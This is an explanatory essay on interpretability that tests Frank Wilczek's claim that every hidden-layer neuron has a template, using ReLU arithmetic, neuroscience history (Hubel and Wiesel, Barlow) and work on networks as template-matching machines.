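# What hidden-layer neurons represent: the template-matching account and the evidence from feature visualisation

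## Hidden units and what it means for one to represent something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of simple steps called layers. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and each number that a hidden layer produces is the activation of one hidden unit, which is loosely analogous to a nerve cell. The program does not specify what these activations represent. The physicist Frank Wilczek proposed in 2011 that every hidden unit has a template and fires when its input matches that template. A rival view is that the meaningful things inside a network are combinations of many units, and that a single unit may not represent anything in particular. Evaluating either claim requires knowing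 what a unit computes, which is easy to state, and what it means for a unit to represent something, which is harder.

### What one unit computes

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network as a series of nested functions. A network of depth three computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input, f₁ and f₂ are hidden layers and f₃ is the output layer. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and each number in the new list is the output of one unit.

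Almost every hidden unit does the same small sum:

activation = ReLU(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers from the preceding layer, w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a single number called the bias. The product w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

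Suppose a unit receives the brightness of four pixels in a row, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and has the weights −1, −1, 1, 1 and a bias of −0.5. If the two pixels on the left are black and the two on the right are white, the weighted sum is 2 and the activation is 1.5. An all-white strip gives a weighted sum of 0, which the bias lowers to −0.5 and ReLU sets to zero. A strip that runs from white to black also gives zero. A faint edge, with 0.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right, gives zero too, because its weighted sum of 0.4 is too small to overcome the bias. The bias is in effect a threshold with its sign reversed, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) noted in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The unit is therefore a crude detector of edges at one place and in one direction.

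A unit in the second hidden layer computes the same sum, but its input x is the list of first-layer activations. Its weights therefore pick out a pattern in those activations, such as "an edge here together with an edge there". This pattern corresponds to a pattern of pixels only indirectly, through whatever the first layer computes, so a unit's weights are a template for the picture itself only in the first hidden layer.

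### Channels in vision networks, feed-forward units in language models

Networks that process images are often convolutional. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, explain the idea as weight-sharing: many units in a layer have the same set of weights, and each applies it at a different place in the image. The design builds in the assumption that a vertical edge or a bird's wing may turn up anywhere. A set of weights that covers a patch of three by three pixels in three colours has 27 entries. Slide it across a picture 224 pixels square and it yields about 50,000 activations, one for each position, all from the same 27 weights and one bias. This whole map of activations is a channel. Because every position in it computes the same function, researchers usually treat the channel as a single unit and ask what it detects, leaving aside where. (Storrs and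 Kriegeskorte use the word "template" for the shared weights themselves, which is a much weaker claim than Wilczek's. Every unit has weights. Whether they amount to a template for something recognisable is another matter.)

Language models have a different layout. Most of them are transformers, a design from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers then process each token's list separately, by the formula

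FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The expression max(0, …) is ReLU, so each column of the weight table W₁, together with its entry in b₁, defines one hidden unit of the kind already described. This is what people usually mean by a "neuron" in a language model. In the original transformer, the list for each token had 512 numbers and each feed-forward layer had 2,048 hidden units. This four-to-one ratio is still typical, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which gives the same formula with a general nonlinear function in place of ReLU.

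Each hidden unit also has a row in the second table, W₂, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the unit's activation. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called a unit's incoming weights a key and its outgoing weights a value, and found that the keys correlated with patterns in the training text. They also noted that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. As in the deeper layers of a vision network, the x in the formula is an internal list of numbers, so any pattern in the text that a unit tracks has to reach it through the layers below.

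### Where the weights come from

The weights start as small random numbers, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the error at the output. The task specifies what the output should be but not what the hidden activations should be, so nobody decides in advance what each hidden unit does.

Hidden units can learn surprisingly orderly roles. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a small network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. The network received a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt") and had to produce the right relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked nationality or age. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six hidden units that received the person's name mainly separated English people from Italian ones. Another tracked the person's generation,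 and another the branch of the family. The network also got the four missing facts right. This early work therefore included single units with interpretable roles. But the researchers also described each person as a distributed pattern over all six units, and no unit in the group stood for Colin. The network thus gives some support to both of the views now in dispute.

### Recording from one cell at a time

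Rumelhart and colleagues could tell what each hidden unit did from its weights because their network was tiny. For anything larger, researchers usually borrow a method from neurophysiology, which is to show the system many things and record what one cell does. The model for such work is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's research on the cat's visual cortex, first reported at length in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). According to Wurtz (2009), in *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel*, they got from their mentor, Stephen Kuffler, the method of searching for the stimulus that activates each neuron. Kuffler had found that spots of light activated cells in the retina.

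Spots did not work as stimuli for cells in the cortex. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that he and Torsten Wiesel failed for about a month before they found a cell that they could record from for nine hours. They got nowhere for the first three or four hours, but then the cell began to fire rapidly as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow was in one narrow range of orientations.

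Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 such cells by their receptive fields. A cell's receptive field is the region of the retina or visual field where a stimulus can influence its firing. They classed 233 of the cells as simple. In a simple cell's field, light on some areas raised the firing rate and light on others suppressed it. The effects added up within an area and opposed each other between areas, so diffuse light did little or nothing. For many of these cells the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than five to ten degrees usually greatly weakened or abolished the response. The four-pixel unit behaves similarly because of its positive and negative weights, and it too does not respond when the whole strip is white.

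The other 70 cells were complex. Many responded to a line at the right orientation almost anywhere in their receptive field, and a map made with small spots did not predict their behaviour. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. The network equivalent is a second-layer unit with positive weights on a row of edge detectors.

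The method is much easier to apply to artificial networks. As Storrs and Kriegeskorte observe, an experimenter can show a network thousands or millions of stimuli, record every unit without fatigue or damage, and switch off any part. But in networks too, a recording shows a unit's preferences only among the stimuli that someone thought to try. Without the edge of the glass slide, Hubel and Wiesel might have gone on thinking that their cell responded to very little.

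### Three senses of "represents"

Machine-learning researchers are often vague about what they mean when they say that a unit represents something, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this at length. A researcher who says that a unit in an image classifier represents dogs could mean at least three things. The unit may respond to dogs, in that pictures of dogs increase its activation. Its activation may carry information about dogs, in that knowing it helps someone guess whether a dog is in the picture. Or the network may use the unit as a sign for dogs, in that later layers use a high activation as evidence of a dog and the output changes accordingly.

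An invented example shows the difference between responding to something and carrying information about it. Suppose we show the classifier 1,000 photographs, half of them with dogs, and a unit's activation exceeds 5 for 450 of the dog pictures and 50 of the others. The unit responds to dogs. It also carries information about them, because a person who sees only whether the activation is above 5 can guess correctly 900 times out of 1,000, compared with about 500 by tossing a coin. (This is about 0.53 bits of information, where 1 bit would be enough to guess correctly every time.) If the unit had instead exceeded 5 for 450 dog pictures and 450 others, it would respond to dogs just as often but carry no information about whether a picture contained one.

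A unit can also carry information about a feature without responding to it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network with two hidden units to decide whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its middle. Both hidden units stay off for a symmetrical row. For any other row, one of them comes on and suppresses the output. The network could not do its task without these units. Each is on for 28 of the 64 possible rows, none of them symmetrical, so finding one unit off raises the chance of symmetry from 8 in 64 to 8 in 36.

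Suppose that the next layer's weights on the invented dog unit are all zero, because a neighbouring unit has much the same responses and the next layer uses that one instead. The invented unit would still respond to dogs exactly as before, and a researcher could still guess correctly nine times in ten from its activation. But fixing that activation at zero, or at a thousand, would not change any output. The unit responds to dogs and carries information about them, but the network does not use it. Weights are rarely exactly zero in trained networks, so for real units use is usually a matter of degree, but the same reasoning applies when the outgoing weights are small or their effects cancel.

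*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, draws a similar distinction. It separates internal states that carry information from states that hold useful information in a usable format, and both from states that the system actually uses. Format matters for a whole layer. Signals from the retina, for example, contain an object's identity, but it is easy to extract only after much further processing. Format hardly matters for a single unit like the invented one, because the next layer needs only one weight and a bias to act on the activation, though it may not do so. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can share a great deal of information with a variable without having any state that plays the role of representing it.

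Showing that a system uses a state requires an intervention. Baker and colleagues cite the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that is active when people see faces. Stimulating it electrically produces face-like percepts, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Such evidence is much stronger than a correlation, but it may not settle what a state is a sign of. If the invented unit had a large outgoing weight to the label "park" and none to "dog", removing it would change the classifier's answers. The network would therefore be using the unit, but as evidence of parks, where people photograph dogs. Baker and colleagues also mention a region of the frog's brain that responds to small, dark, moving spots and controls the snap at prey. After decades, researchers still debate exactly what its activity represents.

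What counts as a mistake also depends on which sense of "represent" is meant. If the claim is only that the dog unit responds to dogs, then its firing at a mop means that it responds to mops too, which is not a mistake. On the information reading, the mop makes the activation a slightly worse guide to dogs, but there is still no error inside the network. The unit can misrepresent a mop as a dog only if its job is to signal dogs. Some philosophers define representation so that such errors must be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports two criteria from Harding (2023), that the system must use the information for its task and that misrepresentation must be possible at least in principle. The 2025 paper drops the second criterion on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures. On either definition, a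 researcher who claims that the network uses the unit's activation as a sign of dogs has to find out whether the later layers also treat the mop as a dog.

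## Wilczek's claim that every hidden neuron has a template

For their annual question in 2011, the editors of the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers which scientific concept would improve everybody's cognitive toolkit. Wilczek (2011), in *Hidden Layers*, nominated the hidden layer. His short essay for general readers is mostly about minds rather than machines, and the claim about templates takes up three sentences. It would be unfair to treat them as a technical theory, but they are definite enough to test, and the idea behind them has a long history.

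Wilczek begins with his experience of learning the piano. At first each note took his full attention, but with practice he came to work in phrases and chords, and he played better with less conscious effort. He thinks something similar happens when people learn a language or a game, and that in each case the brain is probably creating hidden layers. The earliest artificial networks, called perceptrons, had no hidden layers and could not do some quite simple things, such as counting the black circles in a picture. He writes that people realised only in the 1980s how much one or two hidden layers would add. He credits Hubel and Wiesel with showing that the visual cortex extracts features such as boundaries and then assembles them into objects, although assembling whole objects goes well beyond the line and edge detectors they reported.

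Wilczek writes that each "hidden layer neuron has a template" and that it fires exactly when the pattern from the preceding layer matches that template within some tolerance. In other words, he adds, the neuron "defines, and thus creates, a new emergent concept".

Towards the end, Wilczek extends the idea to science. When the physicist Murray Gell-Mann invented "quarks", now the name for the constituents of protons and neutrons, he was naming a puzzling pattern of facts that physicists then had to turn into exact mathematics. Wilczek had a similar experience when he invented "anyons", particles that can exist only in two dimensions. He writes that such names "create new nodes in hidden layers of thought". He calls this a metaphor, and it fits the template passage only loosely, because physicists took years to make the idea of a quark precise, whereas a hidden unit has an exact rule for when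 to fire as soon as its weights are set.

Wilczek offers no theory of how a network acquires the right templates. He says that running a good network is like riding a bicycle once you know how, but that setting one up is much harder. He calls the formation of new hidden layers in neural circuitry a great unsolved problem of science, perhaps the greatest. He seems to have brains in mind. Researchers have had a good procedure for training artificial networks since the 1980s, though it does not guarantee that the hidden units will end up with templates of any particular kind.

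### Four claims in three sentences

Wilczek makes at least four claims in this passage, some of which could be true and others false: that each unit has one template, that the template is a pattern in the preceding layer, that the unit fires if and only if the match is close enough, and that it creates a concept by firing.

Every unit has a list of weights, but Wilczek must mean more than that by a template, because he thinks a template picks out something that deserves to be called a concept. On that reading, evidence could count against his claim by showing that some units have no intelligible template, or that others respond to several unrelated things, such as bicycles and lettuce.

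The claim about where the template is located is the safest, since a hidden unit in a simple layered network receives input only from the preceding layer. But a reader told that a unit has a template for birds wants to know what the unit detects in the picture. Many different pictures might produce a matching pattern in the preceding layer, and nothing in the wiring ensures that they share anything a person would recognise. To describe what the unit detects in the picture, Wilczek must also assume, though he does not say so, that the patterns matching a template all come from one sort of thing in the input.

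"Precisely when" means "if and only if", so a unit with a template for dogs should fire whenever there is a dog and at no other time. The words "within some tolerance" soften this, perhaps too much. A defender could say the tolerance is wide enough to include mops if the unit also fires at them, or too narrow for dachshunds if it misses them. With enough such adjustments, no recording could contradict the claim. To test it fairly, a researcher must therefore say what the template is, and how close a match has to be, before looking at what makes the unit fire. The researcher must also decide what counts as firing, since an artificial unit's activation might be 0.1 or 10.

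Wilczek's claim about concepts cannot be quite equivalent to his claim about firing, though he presents it as a restatement. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, but each hidden unit already has weights and a threshold, and will typically fire for some inputs and not for others. Taken literally, the passage implies that a thousand such units have already created a thousand concepts. One response is to accept this and say that concepts are easy to create and mostly useless. Another is to say that a concept has to serve some purpose, such as helping the network get its answers right. This is probably closer to what Wilczek wants, since he ends by saying that minds mobilise *useful* concepts. But in that case a template is not enough to make a concept. Training also has to make the template useful, and Wilczek has no theory of how it does that.

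His closing formulation is also weaker than the template passage because he describes concepts there as features that hidden *layers* recognise, which does not require a separate neuron for each concept.

### From Pandemonium to back-propagation

The idea of a recogniser made of many small detectors, each with its own pattern, is about fifty years older than Wilczek's essay. Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, described a pattern-recognition machine whose parts he called demons. At the bottom, data demons store the image and pass it on. Computational demons then perform calculations on it. Cognitive demons, one for each pattern the machine can recognise, weigh the results and shriek more loudly the better the evidence fits their pattern. A decision demon picks the loudest. Selfridge's cognitive demons therefore have templates but no tolerance, since no fixed degree of match counts as "on"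 and a demon only has to be louder than the others.

Selfridge chose this design because he thought a collection of nearly independent modules would be easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact in complicated ways. Each cognitive demon has one pattern because the designer gave it one. A modern network is much more like the machine Selfridge wanted to avoid, because training adjusts all its weights together. His design therefore gives little reason to expect one pattern per unit in a modern network.

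Neurophysiologists were developing similar ideas, and the two groups knew each other. Selfridge told Husbands, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, that he had been roommates with Jerry Lettvin, who co-wrote a famous 1959 paper on the frog's eye, and that they regularly discussed the work. Lettvin and his co-workers reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to a different pattern of light in space and time. Horace Barlow, a physiologist who had worked on the same cells, recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that he did not believe much of this at first, though he came to describe the cells as performing "feature extraction".

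Barlow's 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation* is probably the closest neuroscience has come to Wilczek's claim. Barlow summed up his view in five "dogmas". He held that the nervous system is best understood through the interactions of single cells, and that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. He also proposed that each high-level neuron corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for, and that rapid firing corresponds to high certainty that the pattern is present. His account is more specific than Wilczek's because he estimates roughly how complex the concepts are. It is also more cautious, because he treats firing as a matter of degree and holds that a perception corresponds to several active neurons rather than one.

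In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published the Neocognitron, an ancestor of today's convolutional networks. It alternated layers of cells that matched a local pattern with layers of cells that tolerated small shifts in the pattern's position, modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. Nobody specified these patterns in advance. When a cell responded more strongly than its neighbours, the learning rule strengthened the connections that had activated it, so that it matched the same pattern better. After Fukushima had repeatedly shown the network a few patterns, each pattern activated only one cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other pattern. Wilczek's account describes those cells well, but the learning rule was designed to produce them.

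Back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised in 1986, only reduces errors at the output and has no such rule. They reported that hidden units come to represent important features of the task, but said in the same sentence that the *interactions* of these units capture the task's regularities. Today's networks learn by back-propagation, so researchers have to examine the units to find out whether each has one template.

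### Whether one unit's firing is emergent

Wilczek says that hidden layers give a concrete form to the "fashionable but rather vague" idea of emergence. Physicists often use the word fairly precisely. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, follows the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" in applying it to properties that arise from the interactions of many parts and that no part has alone, such as the wetness of water. In Ganguli's account of brains, the parts are neurons, and intelligence emerges from them. A single neuron therefore corresponds to a water molecule, whereas Wilczek needs the emergent property to appear in a single neuron. He could reply that a hidden unit is itself the product of many units in the layer below, so those units correspond to the molecules and its firing corresponds to the wetness.

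The criterion that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, propose helps to assess this reply. They require, at a minimum, a description in fewer and coarser variables that still predicts what the system will do. The coarse variables must "screen off" the fine ones, meaning that someone who knows the coarse variables no longer needs the details. Engineers can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without tracking any molecules. (Much of the literature on language models instead calls an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models get larger. Krakauer and colleagues object to this usage, and it is not what Wilczek means either.)

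A hidden unit compresses its input by turning many numbers into one. But the network's answer still depends on details that the unit discards, because other units in the layer receive the same numbers and pass those details on. One unit's activation is therefore rarely enough to predict the answer.

In a simple layered network, a whole layer has the opposite problem. Its activations determine the answer, so anyone who knows all of them can forget about the picture, but there may be more activations than pixel values. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of about 150,000 numbers, while a first layer with 64 channels of the same height and width has more than three million. Layers near the output of an image classifier are usually much smaller and so come closer to meeting the criterion, but they do so as groups of units rather than as single neurons.

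In a very small network, a single hidden unit's firing can make the details of the input irrelevant. In Rumelhart and colleagues' symmetry network, one hidden unit firing is enough to show that a row is not symmetrical, although both units must be off to show that it is.

Krakauer and colleagues might still hesitate to call this emergence. They distinguish collections of simple parts, such as atoms in a crystal, from systems that adapt or learn and so absorb structure from their surroundings. If extensive training has in effect programmed a property into a system, they would be unlikely to call it emergent. However, one sign of emergence on their list is that a system has discovered a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, which sounds quite like a set of templates. One of their accepted examples is also a property of individual cells: the centre-surround receptive field, in which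 light at the centre and light around it have opposite effects. Their framework therefore leaves some room for Wilczek's claim. But letters work in combination, and the researchers list activations, along with weights, among the low-level details that a higher-level description should make unnecessary.

Krakauer and colleagues' main example of a possible emergent representation in a transformer is also much larger than one unit. Researchers trained OthelloGPT only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues think even this case is uncertain, because another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and because there was only weak evidence that the network used this internal model to predict legal moves.

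### Why depth may not be enough

Wilczek's account of vision, in which early layers find features and later layers assemble them into objects, suggests that concepts become more abstract with depth. In *Absolute abstraction* (2024, revised 2026), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues argue that truly abstract representations require broad training data as well as depth. Their argument uses the renormalisation group, a method from statistical physics for studying a system at larger and larger scales. Each round of the method removes small-scale detail (coarse-graining) and then restores the system to its original size (rescaling). Other researchers had already compared coarse-graining to the passage of data through successive layers. *Absolute abstraction* adds the suggestion that rescaling corresponds to training on a wider variety of data.

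The model treats a layer as a row of units that are each on or off, ordered from the broadest feature to the finest. One round of the transformation adds a new broad feature, which is on half the time and independent of the others, and drops the finest feature. It also moves some probability to the state in which every unit is off, so that describing an input still takes the same number of bits on average. For a given number of bits, repeated rounds lead to the same distribution from any starting point. That distribution is closely related to a simple formula:

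p(s) ∝ e^(−g·m(s))

Here s is a state of the layer, m(s) is the position of the finest feature that is on, and g sets how quickly probability changes with detail. With three units, for example, on-on-off and off-on-off are equally likely, because the second feature is the finest one on in both. If coarse-graining adds no new features, the distribution ends up either completely random or stuck with every unit off.

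The experiments offer some support. One set used deep belief networks, an older kind of generative network, with ten hidden layers. The researchers trained them on handwritten digits, then added letters, pictures of clothing and, in some runs, small photographs. The statistics of the deeper layers generally moved closer to the formula as depth and variety increased together. At a fixed depth, however, they moved closer at first and then away again as the data became more varied. In a second set, the networks compressed each image into 12 units and reconstructed it. Both greater depth and more varied data brought those units closer to the prediction. Orientale Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that the networks and the range of data were limited. They also searched for the ordering of the units that gave the best fit, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive.

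This bears only indirectly on Wilczek's claim. Abstraction here is a property of the statistics of a whole layer, and the predicted distribution is the same whether the data are digits or shoes. The experiments do not test the model's assumption that each unit indicates a feature. If the argument is right, though, a unit's depth in the network does not by itself make its concept general.

### What a hidden unit adds

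The best case for Wilczek is that a hidden unit gives later layers a variable they did not have before. This case does not depend on the physicist's sense of emergence. A simplified version of his own example, counting black circles, shows why the new variable matters.

A network without a hidden layer cannot count the separate black spots in a row of pixels. Its output is a weighted sum of the pixels, each scored 1 if black and 0 if white. A lone black pixel should add one to the count wherever it is, so every weight must be 1. But then two black neighbours count as two spots, although they form only one, because one pixel's contribution to the sum cannot depend on the pixel next to it.

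Now add a hidden unit for each pair of neighbouring pixels, with a weight of 1 on both and a bias of −1. Its activation is 1 if both pixels are black and 0 otherwise. If the output can also draw on the pixels directly, it can compute

number of spots = black pixels − neighbouring black pairs

The row 1 1 1 0 1 has four black pixels and two such pairs, which gives the right answer of two spots.

Each of these hidden units fits Wilczek's description. Its one template is a pair of neighbouring black pixels, and it is on exactly when that pair is present. "Creates" also seems a fair word for what it does, because the hidden layer has a separate number for the pair, which the input lacks. The output can add or subtract that number just as it can a pixel's value, and a further layer could build on these new variables.

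But no hidden unit in this network stands for a spot, the concept a person would use to describe the task. Other hidden units can also do the task. Suppose each hidden unit instead has a weight of 1 on one pixel, −1 on the pixel to its left and a bias of 0 (with an extra white pixel at the start of the row). Each unit is then on only where a spot begins, and the output adds up the hidden activations. For 1 1 1 0 1 this again gives two. The two networks give the same count for every possible row, although one has templates for pairs and the other has templates for left-hand edges. Counting spots requires some new variable, but different variables will work, so a network's success at a task is not evidence that its units have any particular template.

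## What template matching amounts to mathematically

Wilczek's phrase "within some tolerance" suggests a target with a circle around it. The template is the bullseye, and the unit fires if the pattern from the preceding layer lands inside the circle. A little geometry is enough to check whether a ReLU unit works like this, because its weighted sum can take a second form:

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

The weights w and the input x can be treated as arrows with lengths |w| and |x| and an angle θ between them. The cosine of θ is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The angle measures how well the input matches the weights in shape, and |x| measures how strong the input is. Doubling every number in x doubles its length and leaves the angle unchanged. For a given neuron, the activation depends only on the product of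 |x| and cos θ, so a strong input that matches the weights poorly can produce the same activation as a weaker input that matches them well.

The unit fires, meaning its activation is above zero, when w·x is greater than −b. The inputs that make it fire form a half-space, the unbounded region on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more. The weights determine which way the boundary faces, and the bias moves it back and forth.

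### A half-space is not a neighbourhood

Suppose a unit has weights (1, 1), a bias of −1 and the template (1, 1), meaning that both inputs are on at strength 1. A radial-basis unit, an older design, differs in that it measures how far an input x is from a template t, here also (1, 1). Its activation is exp(−|x − t|²), which is 1 at the template and falls towards zero in every direction.

| Input | ReLU unit | Radial-basis unit |
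|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the template | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0), half the pattern at double strength | 1 | 0.14 |
| (3, 0), half the pattern at triple strength | 2 | 0.007 |
| (2, 2), the whole pattern at double strength | 3 | 0.14 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the whole pattern at half strength | 0 | 0.61 |

The ReLU unit responds twice as strongly to (3, 0) as to its own template, even though (3, 0) lacks half of the pattern. It does not respond at all to a faint but otherwise perfect copy. The radial-basis unit behaves much more as Wilczek describes, but it responds no more strongly to a brighter copy of the whole pattern than to half of it. That would be a problem in a network that has to recognise the same object in different lighting.

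The ReLU unit has a kind of tolerance for imperfect matches, but it changes with the strength of the input. An input of length 1 must be within 45 degrees of the weights for this unit to fire. The limit is about 69 degrees at length 2 and about 76 at length 3, and it approaches 90 as the input gets stronger.

In some networks Wilczek's wording is exactly right. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs that can only be 1 or 0, with weights of 1 for the first fifty and −1 for the rest. Its template is the pattern with the first fifty inputs on and the others off. The weighted sum is 50 minus the number of inputs that differ from the template, so with a bias of −45 the unit fires if and only if the input matches the template to within a tolerance of four mismatches. Someone who thinks of nerve cells as sending all-or-nothing signals could naturally arrive at Wilczek's description.

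It also holds if all the inputs have the same length, because

|x − w|² = |x|² + |w|² − 2w·x

and the first two terms on the right are then constant, so a larger weighted sum always means a shorter distance. This matters for language models, since most transformers rescale each token's list of numbers to a roughly standard length before a feed-forward layer. The inputs that make a unit fire then form a cap on the surface of a sphere, with the template at its centre. The cap may be very wide in degrees and still be selective. In a space of 512 dimensions, about 95 per cent of random directions lie within five degrees of a right angle to any given template, so a unit that accepted everything within 80 degrees would exclude nearly all of them. Real activity is not random, however, and two patterns that a person would call unrelated may both fall well inside the cap.

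Several ReLU units can also combine to make a later unit respond only near a particular point. For example, four first-layer units can compute ReLU(x₁ − 1), ReLU(1 − x₁), ReLU(x₂ − 1) and ReLU(1 − x₂), which measure how far each input lies above or below 1. A second-layer ReLU unit with a weight of −1 on all four and a bias of 1 then fires only inside a small diamond centred on (1, 1). Its activation is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for both (2, 0) and (3, 0). This unit has a template with a tolerance in the network's input space, but its activation is highest when all four units in the preceding layer are off.

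### Templates that change with the input

Finding what a unit beyond the first hidden layer matches in the network's input requires tracing the calculation back through all the earlier layers. In a ReLU network, this is fairly easy for one input at a time.

For any particular input, each unit is simply on or off. Record this for one layer in a matrix D, with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on, a 0 for each unit that is off, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by D then does the same as applying ReLU, so the first two hidden layers compute

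h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂) = D₂W₂D₁W₁x + D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂)

The second line has the form A[x]x + b[x]. The matrix A[x] = D₂W₂D₁W₁ multiplies the input, and b[x] contains all the terms that come from the biases. Further layers only add more matrices to the product. Each row of A[x] belongs to one unit and has one number for each pixel, so it is that unit's template in the input. The square brackets indicate that A and b depend on x, because x determines which units are on. They change only when a unit switches on or off.

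*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) proved this for a large class of networks, including convolutional ones with ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest activation in each small region). Their earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks* (2017), had described networks as template-matching machines. The result is only approximate for networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid. A layer of D ReLU units can have up to 2ᴰ on/off patterns, so a unit above it may have an enormous number of input templates.

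Two are enough to show the difficulty. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

u = h₁ + h₂

For the input (3, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so u is 2. Only h₁ is on, so the input template is (1, −1). For the input (1, 3), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so u is again 2, but the input template is now (−1, 1), the negative of the first.

The template for u in the preceding layer is also odd, because no input can match it. The weights of u are (1, 1), so an exact match would need h₁ and h₂ to be equally active. But h₁ is on only if the first pixel is brighter and h₂ only if the second is, so they are never both on. Whenever u fires, the activity in the preceding layer is therefore 45 degrees away from the template.

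Yet u is easy to understand. It computes the difference in brightness between two pixels, regardless of which is brighter, much as many of Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells responded to a line regardless of exactly where it fell. One could reasonably say that it detects a boundary. It represents this one concept but has two opposite templates in the input, and its template in the preceding layer never fully appears.

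A single template can sometimes be replaced by a fixed list of templates, with the unit's activation equal to the score of the best match on the list. This works for u, whose activation is always the larger of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed that it also works for a whole network if no layer after the first has negative weights. Trained networks normally do have negative weights in later layers, which makes the matching what they call greedy. Each layer selects its own matches before passing the results on, so the final result may not be the best match overall.

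### What the templates of a real network look like

Each row of A[x] is easy to compute because it gives the rate at which one unit's activation changes as each pixel changes. Researchers had already been plotting these rates as saliency maps. Balestriero and Baraniuk interpreted the rows as matched filters, which are detectors that multiply an incoming signal by a copy of the signal they are meant to find. A bank of matched filters is the best possible classifier for known signals in a standard kind of random noise.

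They plotted templates for the output classes of networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). The "aeroplane" template for a picture of an aeroplane sometimes looked a bit like an aeroplane, or like its photographic negative. Other templates looked incoherent, although they still gave a high score to the correct class. The formula also applies to hidden units, but these examples were all of outputs, which have the advantage of being trained to detect known classes.

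How much template matching contributes to the predictions depends on the network. One trained without biases classified 76.0 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly using template matching alone. Another, trained with biases and batch normalisation (which recentres and rescales activations), reached 80.6 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 34.6 per cent when the researchers left b[x] out of its predictions, so a close match with a template was clearly not enough to determine this network's answer.

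A result about memorisation is more troubling for the template account. Balestriero and Baraniuk considered an idealised network whose templates for each training image could take any values, up to a limit on their total size. They proved that the best template for the correct class is then a scaled copy of the training image, and that the best template for each wrong class is a fainter negative of it. With ten classes, the positive copy is nine times as strong as each negative. Real networks are not this flexible, but when they compared a small and a large network trained on digits, the large network's templates were closer to this pattern. At the extreme, when the network receives a training photograph of a dog, its template for "dog" is a copy of that photograph, which matches perfectly but contains no information about what dogs have in common.

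### Which of Wilczek's claims survive

His claim about location still holds in full. Whether to call a unit's weights a template is partly a matter of taste, because the weights may describe a pattern that never occurs, as with u.

The claim that a unit "fires precisely when the pattern matches within some tolerance" is true if the inputs are on-off signals and the weights are equal in size, or if all input vectors have the same length (norm). In other cases, it is false on the ordinary meaning of "matches". Redefining a match as a large enough weighted sum would make the claim true of every possible unit.

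Deeper units do not generally have a single template in the picture, contrary to the unstated assumption that every unit does. A unit could still stand for a concept even though no single picture captures what it matches, since u plays a sensible role without having a single input template. The algebra does not settle whether trained units are like this.

### Matching plus a threshold

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, gives a version of the account in which each unit does less. In Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he describes a single neuron as performing a rudimentary kind of pattern detection, sometimes called "template matching", followed by a threshold. Without the threshold, extra layers would add little, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The threshold discards some differences between inputs,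 so the next layer can detect more general patterns.

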